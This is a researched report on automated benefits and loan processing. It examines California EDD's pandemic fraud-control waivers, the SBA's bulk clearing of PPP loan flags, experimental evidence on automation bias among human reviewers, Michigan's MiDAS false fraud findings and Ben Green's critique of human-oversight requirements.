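The tool filed 20% of all claims processed through September. Without it, the average for those months would have been about 32%, hardly better than before the pandemic. The biggest jump, about 33 percentage points, came when EDD introduced ID.me, a commercial service that verifies people's identities before they can file online. The tool therefore accounts for roughly a third of the total rise, and the identity checks account for a little over half. These shares are approximate, partly because EDD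 kept adjusting the tool to file more claims.

The October jump in EDD's automatic filing rate also looks bigger than it was, because the rate covered only online claims and anyone who failed the identity check had to file by phone or on paper. In the first eight weeks, almost 144,000 people whom ID.me considered genuine failed the check, about 20% of that group. If the software filed 90% of claims from the people who passed, it filed claims for about 72% of the genuine claimants who tried. On that rough estimate, the identity checks raised automatic filing by about 15 points, and some of the remaining work had moved to a slower queue.

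### The alerts that managers removed

When EDD doubted a claimant's identity, it normally put a stop payment alert on the claim. The alert held back payments while staff checked the person's documents, and eligible claimants who passed the check then received the payments they had missed. Early in the pandemic, EDD's leaders looked for barriers to payment they could remove and chose these alerts. They believed other safeguards would still stop payments to people with unconfirmed identities.

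They were partly right. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021) found that other safeguards blocked future payments on most of the affected claims. But those safeguards didn't block payments for the weeks before a person applied. These payments were larger because EDD, in another emergency measure, had told staff to backdate new claims automatically to the day the person reported losing work.

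One person applied on August 3, 2020, and reported being unemployed since February 2. EDD stopped payment the same day, then waived the alert and paid almost $22,000 for the previous 26 weeks. Other safeguards prevented further payments, but EDD never managed to confirm the person's identity.

EDD kept waiving these alerts for four months, until August 2020. It paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims from people whose identities it couldn't confirm. It also paid $490 million on another 93,000 claims from people whose identities it confirmed only later.

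More than half of these 170,000 claims therefore came from people who had given their real identities, and the waiver got them their money sooner. But two thirds of the money went to people whose identities EDD never confirmed. They received an average of about $13,000 each, compared with $5,300 for the others. Some of the unconfirmed claimants may have been genuine but didn't answer EDD's request for documents. The auditor thought EDD was unlikely to recover much of what it had paid on suspicious claims.

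If all the unconfirmed claims were fraudulent, the average loss per waived alert was about $5,900. Under the cost rule for reviews, checking documents would have been worthwhile unless the cost of the check plus the harm from delay exceeded that amount. The harm could be serious for someone who couldn't buy food or pay rent. EDD might have avoided much of the loss by paying for current weeks and holding back the backdated money until it confirmed the person's identity. Managers could have discovered the problem through a small trial, one of the ordinary controls on rule changes, before they waived the alerts on thousands of claims.

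The waiver accounts for only about a tenth of the $10.4 billion that EDD paid on suspicious claims between March and December 2020. Slow reviews also contributed to the losses. Until late July, two employees handled daily reports of suspicious claims and stopped payments by hand. On the six days the auditor examined, each report listed more than 1,000 claims. Payments on a claim could continue until an employee reached it, so a long queue gave fraudsters more time to collect.

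### Late payments and frozen cards

EDD's managers had good reason to hurry. EDD made a first payment within 21 days on 80% of ordinary unemployment claims filed from April through September 2020, down from 88% for claims filed in 2019. More than 800,000 people waited longer. The call centre answered fewer than 1% of calls at the start of the surge, so many people couldn't find out why their money was late. Even more people would probably have waited without the emergency tool, which was already in use during those months.

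It was also hard to tell how many people were waiting on EDD. In December 2020 EDD reported a backlog of about 685,700 claims, but fewer than 20,000 were waiting for payment because of work EDD hadn't done. About half of the backlog was waiting for claimants to send a form, and many other claims needed work that didn't affect whether EDD could issue a payment. A manager who mistook the larger figure for the number of people owed money could easily waive more checks than necessary.

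Paying people faster could also leave them in debt. In March 2020 the state official who oversaw EDD told it to pay some claimants before deciding whether they met important eligibility requirements, and EDD extended the order to most eligibility decisions. The federal government hadn't waived those requirements, so EDD still had to make the decisions later, and people who had applied honestly might have to repay their benefits.

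EDD then overcorrected. In September 2020 Bank of America, which issued EDD's benefit cards, gave it a list of more than 309,000 accounts that the bank believed were fraudulent. EDD agreed with the bank on 271,000 of them and added 73,000 of its own, and the bank froze all 344,000. Some belonged to genuine claimants, who told reporters that they couldn't pay their bills or feed their families.

After a public outcry, EDD asked the bank in early October to unfreeze every account. EDD had done no analysis to support the request, and the bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. A consultant considered 72,000 of the accounts low-risk, but the bank would not release the money until EDD verified each claimant. By December 10, EDD had verified about 7,500 people. At that rate, it would have needed about two years to verify the low-risk claimants alone.

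In its reply to the audit, the Employment Development Department (2021) said it had paid more than $112 billion since March 2020, compared with $22.9 billion in 2010, the worst full year of the previous recession. It acknowledged struggling to pay people on time while preventing fraud, and it blamed the federal government for giving states too little support. In December 2020 it had an outside firm screen all 9.7 million unique claims and stopped payment on 1.4 million of them. It had already paid $19.5 billion to the people whose identities it wanted to check.

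### How the SBA cleared 1.7 million loans

Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), small businesses didn't have to repay a loan if they spent it on wages, rent and other permitted costs. Private lenders made the loans and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them in full. When a borrower asked for forgiveness, the lender made a decision and the SBA then paid the lender whatever amount it forgave, so approving forgiveness was much like paying a claim.

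By August 8, 2020, lenders had approved 5.2 million loans worth about $525 billion, about 66% of the programme's eventual total. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) found that the SBA approved this money before its full fraud-control process was in place. For most of these loans, the flags came too late to stop the original payment, but they could still delay forgiveness or keep the borrower from getting a second loan.

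SBA OIG's *SBA’s Paycheck Protection Program Loan Review Processes* (2022), from the agency's inspector general, describes how the SBA handled the flagged loans:

1. Automated rules checked all 5.2 million loans and flagged about 1.96 million, or 38%.
2. Analysts used the results of completed manual reviews to identify groups of loans with few signs of serious problems. One such group was loans of $150,000 or less that had no fraud-related flags and not too many flags of other kinds.
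3. A contractor used the results of 20,000 manual reviews to build a machine-learning model, which found more loans that the SBA could clear without a manual review.
4. Contractors reviewed loans with unresolved flags by hand and sent those that needed further action to the SBA for another review.

Together, the analysts and the model cleared about 1.7 million loans, 87% of those flagged, without a manual review. Reviewing all 1.96 million flagged loans by hand would have been impractical. By December 2023, more than three years after manual reviews began, the SBA had reviewed 405,000 PPP loans by hand. At that pace, reviewing every flagged loan would have taken about 15 years, while the law gave the SBA 90 days to pay a lender after receiving its forgiveness decision.

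Even with the bulk clearances, the SBA missed that deadline for more than 107,000 loans worth $66.4 billion. Borrowers didn't know whether they would have to repay, which could affect their business decisions.

The model could repeat, across hundreds of thousands of loans, any mistakes in the 20,000 reviews it was based on. The SBA reduced this risk by also reviewing a random sample of loans by hand. But according to *The Great Pandemic Swindle*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, an outside auditor found that the SBA had accepted, without checking, its contractor's decisions on loans marked as needing no further action. The auditor also found that the SBA had paid lenders $49 billion to forgive loans that were still under review because they had been flagged. The SBA disputed how serious these problems were.

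### The days when flags disappeared

POGO sued for the SBA's data and found that the agency had closed most of its flags on a few days.

| Date | Flags closed | Share of all flags in the data |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2020 | 953,302 | 22.3% |
| January 5, 2021 | About 290,000 | 6.7% |
| January 6, 2021 | Nearly 1.8 million | 41.6% |
| January 16, 2021 | About 28,500, for loans above $2 million | Less than 1% |

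These figures count flags, and one loan could have several. POGO's data contained 4.3 million flags on nearly 2.3 million loans, an average of 1.9 per loan, and one loan had 13. Closing 1.8 million flags in a day didn't mean clearing 1.8 million loans, because a loan could lose one flag and remain on hold because of another.

Different sources also count different sets of loans. The inspector general's 1.96 million covers loans made in 2020. POGO counted flags applied through September 2021, and a later SBA total of 3.7 million flagged loans covers the whole programme. On January 26, 2021, the SBA said it had found "anomalies" in about 4.7% of the loan data from the first round, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *SBA addresses PPP loan review issues* (2021). That would be about 244,000 loans, close to the 260,000 that remained after the bulk clearances. The SBA may therefore have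 described only the flags still open, and it did not indicate that the software had originally flagged 38% of loans.

An agency can close many flags in one day without being careless. If it decides that a certain kind of flag on a small loan isn't worth pursuing, software can apply that decision to every such loan overnight. An SBA memo of November 19, 2020, allowed staff to clear in batches certain flags that the agency considered low-risk. A memo of December 30 allowed loans of $150,000 or less to go through without manual review, depending on the results of an automated analysis. The biggest closures came 19 days after the first memo and seven days after the second, so they may have resulted from these policies.

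The SBA had another reason to act quickly. A second round of PPP lending opened in mid-January, and businesses with open flags couldn't get another loan. Clearing the flags helped eligible businesses, but it also removed an obstacle for anyone who had cheated in the first round.

The closures on January 16 were less serious than they look, because the SBA's policy still required a review of every loan of at least $2 million. The Treasury secretary had promised a full review of every loan above $2 million, and the SBA closed 99.1% of the flags marking those loans in one day. But four days later it began reviewing large loans by hand. It abandoned the full review only in June 2021, when it dropped the requirement, partly because it was missing the 90-day deadline. It had missed that deadline on 98.2% of the large loans it had finished processing by that May.

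### What inspectors found in the loan files

The best test of the SBA's clearances involves a small group of flagged loans. In the first round, the SBA approved loans without checking borrowers against Do Not Pay, a US Treasury system that lets agencies check whether someone has died, owes the government money or is barred from receiving federal funds. The inspector general later found 57,473 potentially ineligible loans, of which 25,634 still needed a review after a rule change and some cancellations.

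SBA OIG's *SBA's Eligibility and Forgiveness Review of PPP Loans Made to Borrowers* (2024) examined a random sample of 176 of those loans.

| What inspectors concluded | Loans in the sample |
|---|---|
| The SBA had resolved the flag properly | 84 |
| The SBA had used a general memo that didn't cover the flag | 49 |
| The loan file didn't contain enough evidence for the decision | 43 |

Inspectors took separate samples of loans flagged for debts, deaths and bans, and estimated from them that the SBA had forgiven 12,234 of the 25,634 loans, or 48%, without verifying that the borrower was eligible. Those loans were worth more than $1.4 billion. Some of the 12,234 borrowers may have been eligible, because a reviewer could have made the right decision and failed to keep the documents.

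The 49 loans cleared by memo are more troubling. The SBA had meant these memos for low-risk loans without alerts, and none of the memos dealt with Do Not Pay matches. The inspector general had referred all 49 loans, and the SBA's own review plan required staff to examine such referrals by hand. The memos may have been sensible for the loans they were meant to cover, but they did not justify ignoring a match with a death record.

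The SBA acknowledged that it might have closed some of these flags by mistake, but estimated that the error affected only 0.0001% of PPP loans. That is about a dozen loans in the entire programme, while inspectors had found 49 in their sample alone. After re-examining the 49, the SBA said it had cleared 40 correctly, but inspectors rejected its explanations.

Part of the dispute was about the law. The SBA argued that some borrowers with overdue federal debts were eligible because PPP rules barred only people who had failed to repay loans that the government had made or guaranteed. The inspectors pointed to a broader law covering other debts, such as money owed to the Social Security Administration. Checking the matches more carefully wouldn't have settled these cases, because the two sides agreed that the debts existed but disagreed about whether they made the borrowers ineligible.

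The SBA still had a chance to stop payment on another group of loans, 9,013 with Do Not Pay matches that the inspector general reported to it before lenders had paid out all the money. But the SBA reviewed only loans whose borrowers had applied for forgiveness, and borrowers couldn't apply until they had received and spent all the money. After cancellations and a change in the rules on student debt, 1,799 of the loans, worth more than $89 million in total, still needed a review, but lenders paid them out anyway.

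### Flags that were wrong or out of date

More than half of the original Do Not Pay matches, 31,115 loans, stopped being grounds for refusal when the government changed a rule. The Treasury, at the Department of Education's request, waived the ban on federal loans to people who were behind on federal student debt. The SBA published the corresponding change to PPP eligibility in March 2021. This was also a class-wide override, but it applied to one clearly defined reason for refusal, and the new rule was public.

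A flag for possible criminal records, the SBA's third most used with 553,997 uses, had a similar history. At first the programme excluded people with many kinds of criminal charges or convictions. After a court found the policy unlawful, the government limited it mainly to fraud and similar crimes, and later narrowed it further. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that 24% of the businesses affected by the original policy were Black-owned. A reviewer who enforced every such flag could have refused money to businesses that had become eligible.

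SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) reports that the agency flagged 3.7 million PPP loans and had identified 188,000 of them, about 5%, as likely fraudulent. That supports the SBA's claim that most flagged loans were honest, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often the flags were wrong. The SBA used the model to clear many loans, so any fraud the model missed would make the 5% figure too low. The figure also leaves out borrowers who were ineligible but hadn't committed fraud.

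GAO reports that the SBA's inspector general found more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent PPP and disaster loans, while the SBA itself estimated about $36 billion in likely fraud across its pandemic programmes. The inspector general used a much broader definition, so the difference doesn't show how much fraud the SBA missed.

Wrong or unexplained flags caused problems for borrowers in early 2021. The SBA initially refused a second loan to anyone with a flag on the first, according to Roach (2021) in the trade publication *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*. The article's headline reported that 85% of PPP lenders had unresolved flags, based on polls of viewers of a daily show for lenders. The viewers weren't a random sample, but the polls suggest the problem was widespread.

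In February the SBA let lenders resolve some flags by certifying that a borrower was eligible (Orrick, 2021). It also began explaining flags to lenders in more detail and clearing them when lenders supplied confirmation and documents, according to an SBA webinar (2021). Lenders dealt directly with borrowers and could quickly correct a mistyped number. But a lender's certification was weaker evidence than an independent check, because lenders earned fees for making the loans and the government covered their losses if a borrower didn't repay.

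### Getting the money back later

An agency can pay quickly and check afterwards, but it has to finish the checks and be able to recover the money. The SBA began marking forgiven loans for possible recovery in July 2021. In May 2024, 37,938 loans worth about $4.6 billion were still marked, and the SBA had not finished the reviews when SBA OIG's *SBA's Actions to Address Forgiven PPP Loans Subsequently Flagged as Potentially Ineligible* (2025) came out that April.

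Two loan specialists had examined each loan, but a more senior team had to approve any decision to demand repayment. The SBA said its computer system couldn't yet handle those later steps, and the agency couldn't say when the system would be ready. The delay left borrowers in doubt and made the government less likely to get its money back, because old debts are generally harder to collect.

Loans of $25,000 or less made up 69% of the total, 26,234 loans, but only about 10% of the money. SBA officials had told the inspectors that they might not pursue these loans even if the borrowers were ineligible. Collecting a small debt can cost more than it brings in, but the SBA gave the inspectors no cost analysis. Its $25,000 limit came from a memo about small differences in borrowers' paperwork, while these reviews concerned whether borrowers were entitled to any of the money.

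The SBA replied that its policy was to review loans of every size and that it had closed 4,417 reviews of small loans, all with full approval. Those approvals are weak evidence that the flags were wrong. A review that ended in full approval could finish once the second specialist agreed, but one that found a problem had to wait for the senior team. As long as that team couldn't complete its step, every completed review would be an approval. The SBA agreed to finish the remaining reviews and write formal procedures for recovering money.

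### Telling triage from blind clearance

An agency can make a reasoned decision to clear flags without reading each file, but it needs to know what the flag is for, have evidence of how often it is right, and consider what happens if a cleared case turns out to be bad. The changes to the wage and student-debt rules largely meet this standard because the law had changed. The SBA also had reasonable grounds for clearing small loans with few flags, since it had reviewed similar loans and each mistake would cost relatively little. Its failure to check the contractor's decisions weakens that justification.

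EDD's removal of the stop payment alerts fails the test. Its leaders had a reason to think the change was safe, but they hadn't checked whether the other safeguards covered backdated payments. EDD's request to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts was no better supported, though it would have helped many genuine claimants.

The SBA used general memos to clear Do Not Pay matches. It had considered which loans were low-risk, but it then applied those decisions to flags they didn't cover. Inspectors recommended supervisory reviews to prevent this, but the SBA refused, saying managers had the right to decide how much risk to accept. Managers do need that freedom in an emergency, but they can't knowingly accept a risk when staff clear the flag by mistake.

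### Paying quickly without waiving as much

The choice between speed and fraud control depends partly on what an agency built before the emergency. POGO cites a paper by the economist David Autor and others arguing that some other rich countries could target business aid quickly because they already had systems for monitoring workers' hours and topping up their pay. The United States had no such system, so it offered PPP loans to almost every small business. The paper estimates that only 23% to 34% of the money supported jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. POGO also cites a study in which early problems getting PPP money hurt employment even at businesses that eventually received it, so the low estimate doesn't justify delay.

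The SBA points to its later aid programmes as proof that early checks work. In 2021 it screened restaurants before paying them, and it referred only 0.75% of that programme's money to the inspector general as likely fraud. But its projected figure for PPP was just 0.93%, or $7.4 billion out of $792 billion. Either most of the PPP money went to honest borrowers despite the late checks, or the SBA's method missed much of the fraud, so the comparison can't show how much the early checks helped.

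California is a clearer example of a check that could have prevented losses without slowing most claims. EDD estimated that it had paid about $810 million on roughly 45,000 claims whose details matched people in prison or jail. By 2016, 35 states were comparing unemployment claims with state prison records, but California wasn't. An automatic comparison would have flagged the matching claims for review and let the rest go ahead.

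## Why do reviewers accept what the system tells them?

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial, which is enough to explain why they rarely disagreed with the software. Other failures are harder to explain, because a reviewer may have the file open and enough time to read it, yet still accept an output that the file contradicts. Psychologists have studied this behaviour for decades in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, but only some of their findings apply to claims processing.

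### Automation bias and complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency is a failure to check the machine's work, and it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw their attention away from the automated ones. Automation bias is a failure to act on evidence that contradicts the machine.

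Suppose software misreads the date of a scan and recommends denying the claim because the patient's cover appears to have lapsed. A complacent examiner, busy with a billing code on the same claim, never checks the date. An examiner with automation bias opens the record, sees the correct date and denies the claim anyway. A lighter workload might prevent the first examiner's mistake, but it may not help the second, who has already seen the correct date.

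Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention, and a person can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. They also concluded that both affect experts as well as novices.

Later experiments separated complacency from automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a decision aid that worked, then made it fail for the first time by giving either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more. A mistaken recommendation to deny a claim may therefore be more dangerous than a blank field, although the participants were running a simulated control process, not reviewing claims.

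The conclusion about experts now looks too strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that did find bias in similar conditions found much less of it. An experienced claims examiner resembles those experts, but she may have little stake in any one of the hundreds of files she reads in a month.

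### Experiments on officials, caseworkers and volunteers

Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers know little about how human review of automated decisions works in real conditions. The closest evidence comes from experiments on similar judgments.

In one series of studies on public-sector decisions, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. However, this comparison could not show whether participants trusted both sources too much.

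The second experiment in the series found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern didn't appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

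Selective adherence would do a different kind of harm in an exception queue. An examiner who doubts most fraud flags but accepts those on claimants who fit her stereotype of a fraudster will correct many errors, but the errors she misses will fall mostly on that group. Her overall rate of agreement with the software could still look normal.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Officers like these can resist a bad recommendation, but they won't change their minds in response to a good one when they are wrong.

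In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people improve an algorithm's output when they can change it. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used short profiles of American pupils to predict how each had ranked in a mathematics test. They chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources almost always agreed, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other saw it already filled in and could change it.

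People who could change the estimate did so 63% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting it. But their final predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't change it. They also changed the model's estimates less than the other person's, even though the estimates were nearly identical.

The most worrying result concerns large errors, defined as estimates at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants altered 60% of these estimates, compared with 64% of the better ones, and made smaller changes to them. Sele and Chugunova concluded that the reviewers had failed as an emergency brake. However, participants had only the profile that the model had already used, so they could not have told when a pupil had done far better than it suggested. A claims reviewer who can open a medical record or telephone the clinic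 can check for such errors in ways these participants could not.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave people evidence that contradicted the machine. In the first of two experiments, 150 Spanish volunteers read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Half the volunteers saw its assessment before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards.

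In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its answer first got both right, compared with 35.1% of those working alone, so seeing the answer first helped about as much as it hurt in the third case.

Those who judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Judging first therefore helped only until they saw the software's assessment.

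Of the 150 volunteers, 25 (16.7%) gave the AI's wrong answer and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option, so the 25 may understate the AI's influence. A claims reviewer who is unsure whether to trust the file or the software can also compromise, for example by paying part of the claim or asking for another document. A log that counts only full agreement with the software would leave out these compromises.

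The second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, found a smaller version of the same effect. When testimony pointed to innocence and the AI pointed to guilt, people who had seen the AI's assessment rated guilt at 28.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 18.1 for people who hadn't seen it.

A randomised trial of caseworkers comes closest to benefits work, and it tested the kind of text a language model produces. Nava, which built a chatbot to explain benefit rules, reports that 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered multiple-choice questions from hypothetical clients. Experts had verified the correct answers. Without suggestions, caseworkers got 49% right. The researchers varied the accuracy of the suggestions from 53% to 100%, and suggestions that were at least 96% correct raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 points.

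That result is a strong argument for giving staff good advice. It also shows that caseworkers relied on the advice too little, because they answered only about 76% of questions correctly with suggestions that were almost always right. They must have rejected correct advice on roughly one question in five. Training them to be more sceptical of the chatbot could have made their answers worse.

### How often people follow wrong advice

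Two studies measured how often people drop a correct answer, or switch to an incorrect one, after seeing an AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The important question was whether the figure exceeded 25%.

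| Study | People | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Military cadets | 3.9% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | General public | 9.0% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Medical experts | 7% of all assessments made with AI |
| Agudo and colleagues | Spanish volunteers | 16.7% of participants, in the case where the AI was wrong |

These rates have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the groups. For example, the 7% for medical experts is 38 harmful changes out of 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In the same study, the AI's advice led experts to correct a wrong answer 29 times, so more changes across the 25% line were harmful than helpful.

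The cadets, members of the public and medical experts in these studies all formed their own view before they saw the AI's. Claims reviewers usually open a file that already has a flag or recommendation on it. The rates at which cadets and experts acted on bad advice may therefore be too low for claims work. Those rates also exclude problems people missed because the system hadn't flagged anything.

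### What makes reliance worse in a queue

Time pressure may be one reason reviewers accept what the system tells them, but the direct evidence is mixed and comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts followed wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without a time limit, but their mistakes were larger under time pressure. The comparison rests on only 38 harmful changes, too few to rule out a moderate effect on how often experts followed wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding on complacency is a better reason to worry about busy claims departments because it concerns people with competing tasks.

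Those departments may be getting busier. TechSpot, citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that employment in the claims-adjusting sector fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. At the insurer Lemonade, automation handles about 55% of claims. If those are the easier ones, the remaining staff have fewer but harder claims, and a productivity target set for the old mix of claims will leave them short of time.

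Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. In the worked example of 10,000 daily claims, the software gets 99% of its most confident decisions right, so a reviewer checking 15 of those decisions an hour would encounter an error about every seven hours. In the exception queue, where one decision in six is wrong, the same reviewer would encounter one every 24 minutes. Wickens and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a failure follows a long run of correct outputs, though again in process control. A well-chosen threshold therefore saves reviewers time and helps them stay alert, while requiring staff to confirm every automated decision could make them less attentive.

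A default answer does more harm when changing it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels supposedly suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, by contrast, participants only had to replace the number on the screen, and most did. In many claims systems, agreeing takes a click while disagreeing requires a reason code, a note and perhaps a supervisor. Records of overrides are useful, but asking for a note only from reviewers who disagree can discourage them from disagreeing.

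Prison officials in Catalonia use a screen of this kind, with one button to confirm a prisoner's risk rating and another to modify it. They disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer too much, because the 3.2% covers every rating and most of the low-risk ones may be right.

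Explanations are a popular remedy, and language models can now write them cheaply. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants received AI recommendations while predicting people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and some groups also received a language model's analysis of each recommendation. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy, how often people followed wrong recommendations, or how often they rejected right ones. Explanations also did not increase the Dutch police officers' trust in recommendations. These experiments show that a reader can receive several paragraphs of reasoning and be no better at telling when the machine is wrong, but they don't show that explanations make reliance worse.

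Participants in *Engaging with AI* (2025) said detailed reasoning was helpful, but it barely changed how much they relied on the system. Showing the AI's confidence level worked better, leading people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This depends on accurate scores, because a reviewer who sees high confidence beside a misread date has less reason to check it.

Another option is to show no recommendation when the software is unsure, so that the reviewer has nothing to defer to. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, meaning that clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. People seem to read meaning into a blank field, and examiners might likewise take a missing fraud flag as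 a sign that the claim is clean.

Blame can make agreement the sensible choice even for a reviewer with excellent judgment. Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's view, that the software is wrong. If she agrees with a wrong output, she suffers a penalty A. If she overrides a right one, she suffers a penalty D. A reviewer who wants to minimise her own expected penalty will override only when

q > D / (A + D).

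If the penalties for overriding a right output and accepting a wrong one are equal, a reviewer overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for overriding a right output is nine times as large, she has to be 90% sure the output is wrong. When she is between 50% and 90% sure, she then accepts outputs she believes are mistaken. An observer could easily take this for automation bias, but training her to think more critically would not change it.

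Former employees say naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays put case managers under lopsided penalties of this sort. Experiments seldom reproduce such penalties. Sele and Chugunova paid participants up to 15 Swiss francs, based only on accuracy, and participants in Agudo's study did not risk losing a job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does list accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that appear to affect the strength of automation bias.

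### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties, reopening claims from as far back as 2007. MiDAS made many of the fraud findings alone, while staff had some part in others, which allows a rare field comparison between the two.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93% of those the state had re-examined so far were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it had reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated cases and was starting on roughly 28,000 that the computer had identified but which "had some level of staff involvement".

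By August 2017 the review had grown to more than 62,000 cases. The state reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The cases involved people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed, so the 70% rate avoids the main weakness of the reversal rates in the nursing-home disputes.

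Government Technology described the error rate in the staff-involved cases as lower than 93% but still significant. The state's totals imply that it was at least about 41%. If 93% of the first 20,000 cases were wrong, they account for 18,600 of the 44,000 reversals, leaving 25,400 among the other 42,000 cases. Staff were involved in about 28,000 of those. Even if all of the remaining 14,000 were wrong, at least 11,400 of the staff-involved cases must have been wrong too.

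| Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| First fully automated cases reviewed | 93% |
| Cases with some staff involvement | At least about 41%, but below 93% |
| All cases in the final review | 70% |

False accusations were less common when staff were involved, but the error rate was still too high for any benefit agency to defend. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to the staff, because Michigan didn't assign cases at random and employees may have handled the kinds in which fraud was more common. "Some level" of involvement could also mean anything from interviewing the claimant to completing a form. The figures don't separate automation bias from heavy workloads, bad instructions or missing evidence. But they do show that agencies can't assume a person somewhere in the process will catch most of a very bad system's mistakes.

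Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and now requires staff to review every accusation. In *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (Bridge Michigan, 2021), a lawyer for claimants said that people still called him every day with problems like those of the MiDAS years. His callers are a selected group, so their complaints are a reason to doubt the reform but don't measure how well it works.

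### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Requirements like Michigan's are common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 40 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests they can't. He concludes that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and give agencies and vendors a reviewer to blame when something goes wrong.

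Working conditions make the first step more plausible. Reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to a comment by Green quoted in Hindi (2025), in *Green*. The second step matters even when a policy asks for more than a signature. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) reports that Green and a co-author warned in an op-ed against presenting "even 'meaningful' human involvement" as an antidote to algorithmic harm.

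Sele and Chugunova's participants behaved much as Green would predict. Those who could alter the algorithm's estimates were more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't (48 out of 100 against 41), although their predictions were less accurate. Being able to alter the estimates also made participants more willing to use the algorithm (73% of the time against 66%). Most participants still wanted a human to monitor important automated decisions.

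Green proposes putting the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting the system.

The most direct reply is that Green generalises from the wrong people, since experts working on familiar tasks show less automation bias than volunteers, or none. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms more than the claim that they don't in practice, because even an expert can do little with the four minutes per request that one EviCore doctor had.

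A second reply is that flawed oversight can still be better than the alternative. By Michigan's own figures, findings that involved staff were wrong less often than automated ones. The process that algorithms replace can also be poor. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Ho, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect and that error rates in the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system run between 20% and 40%. Compared with that baseline, an imperfect reviewer using imperfect software might still make fewer mistakes, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did when they had good suggestions.

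Both replies are largely compatible with Green's proposal. Each says that oversight works under certain conditions, such as expert reviewers, enough time or accurate advice, and he would require an agency to show that it meets those conditions before relying on oversight. The remaining disagreement is over what an agency should do until then. If it has to wait for proof, claimants may spend longer in a slow, error-prone process. If it doesn't, a system like MiDAS can accuse tens of thousands of people before anyone checks whether reviewers are catching its mistakes.

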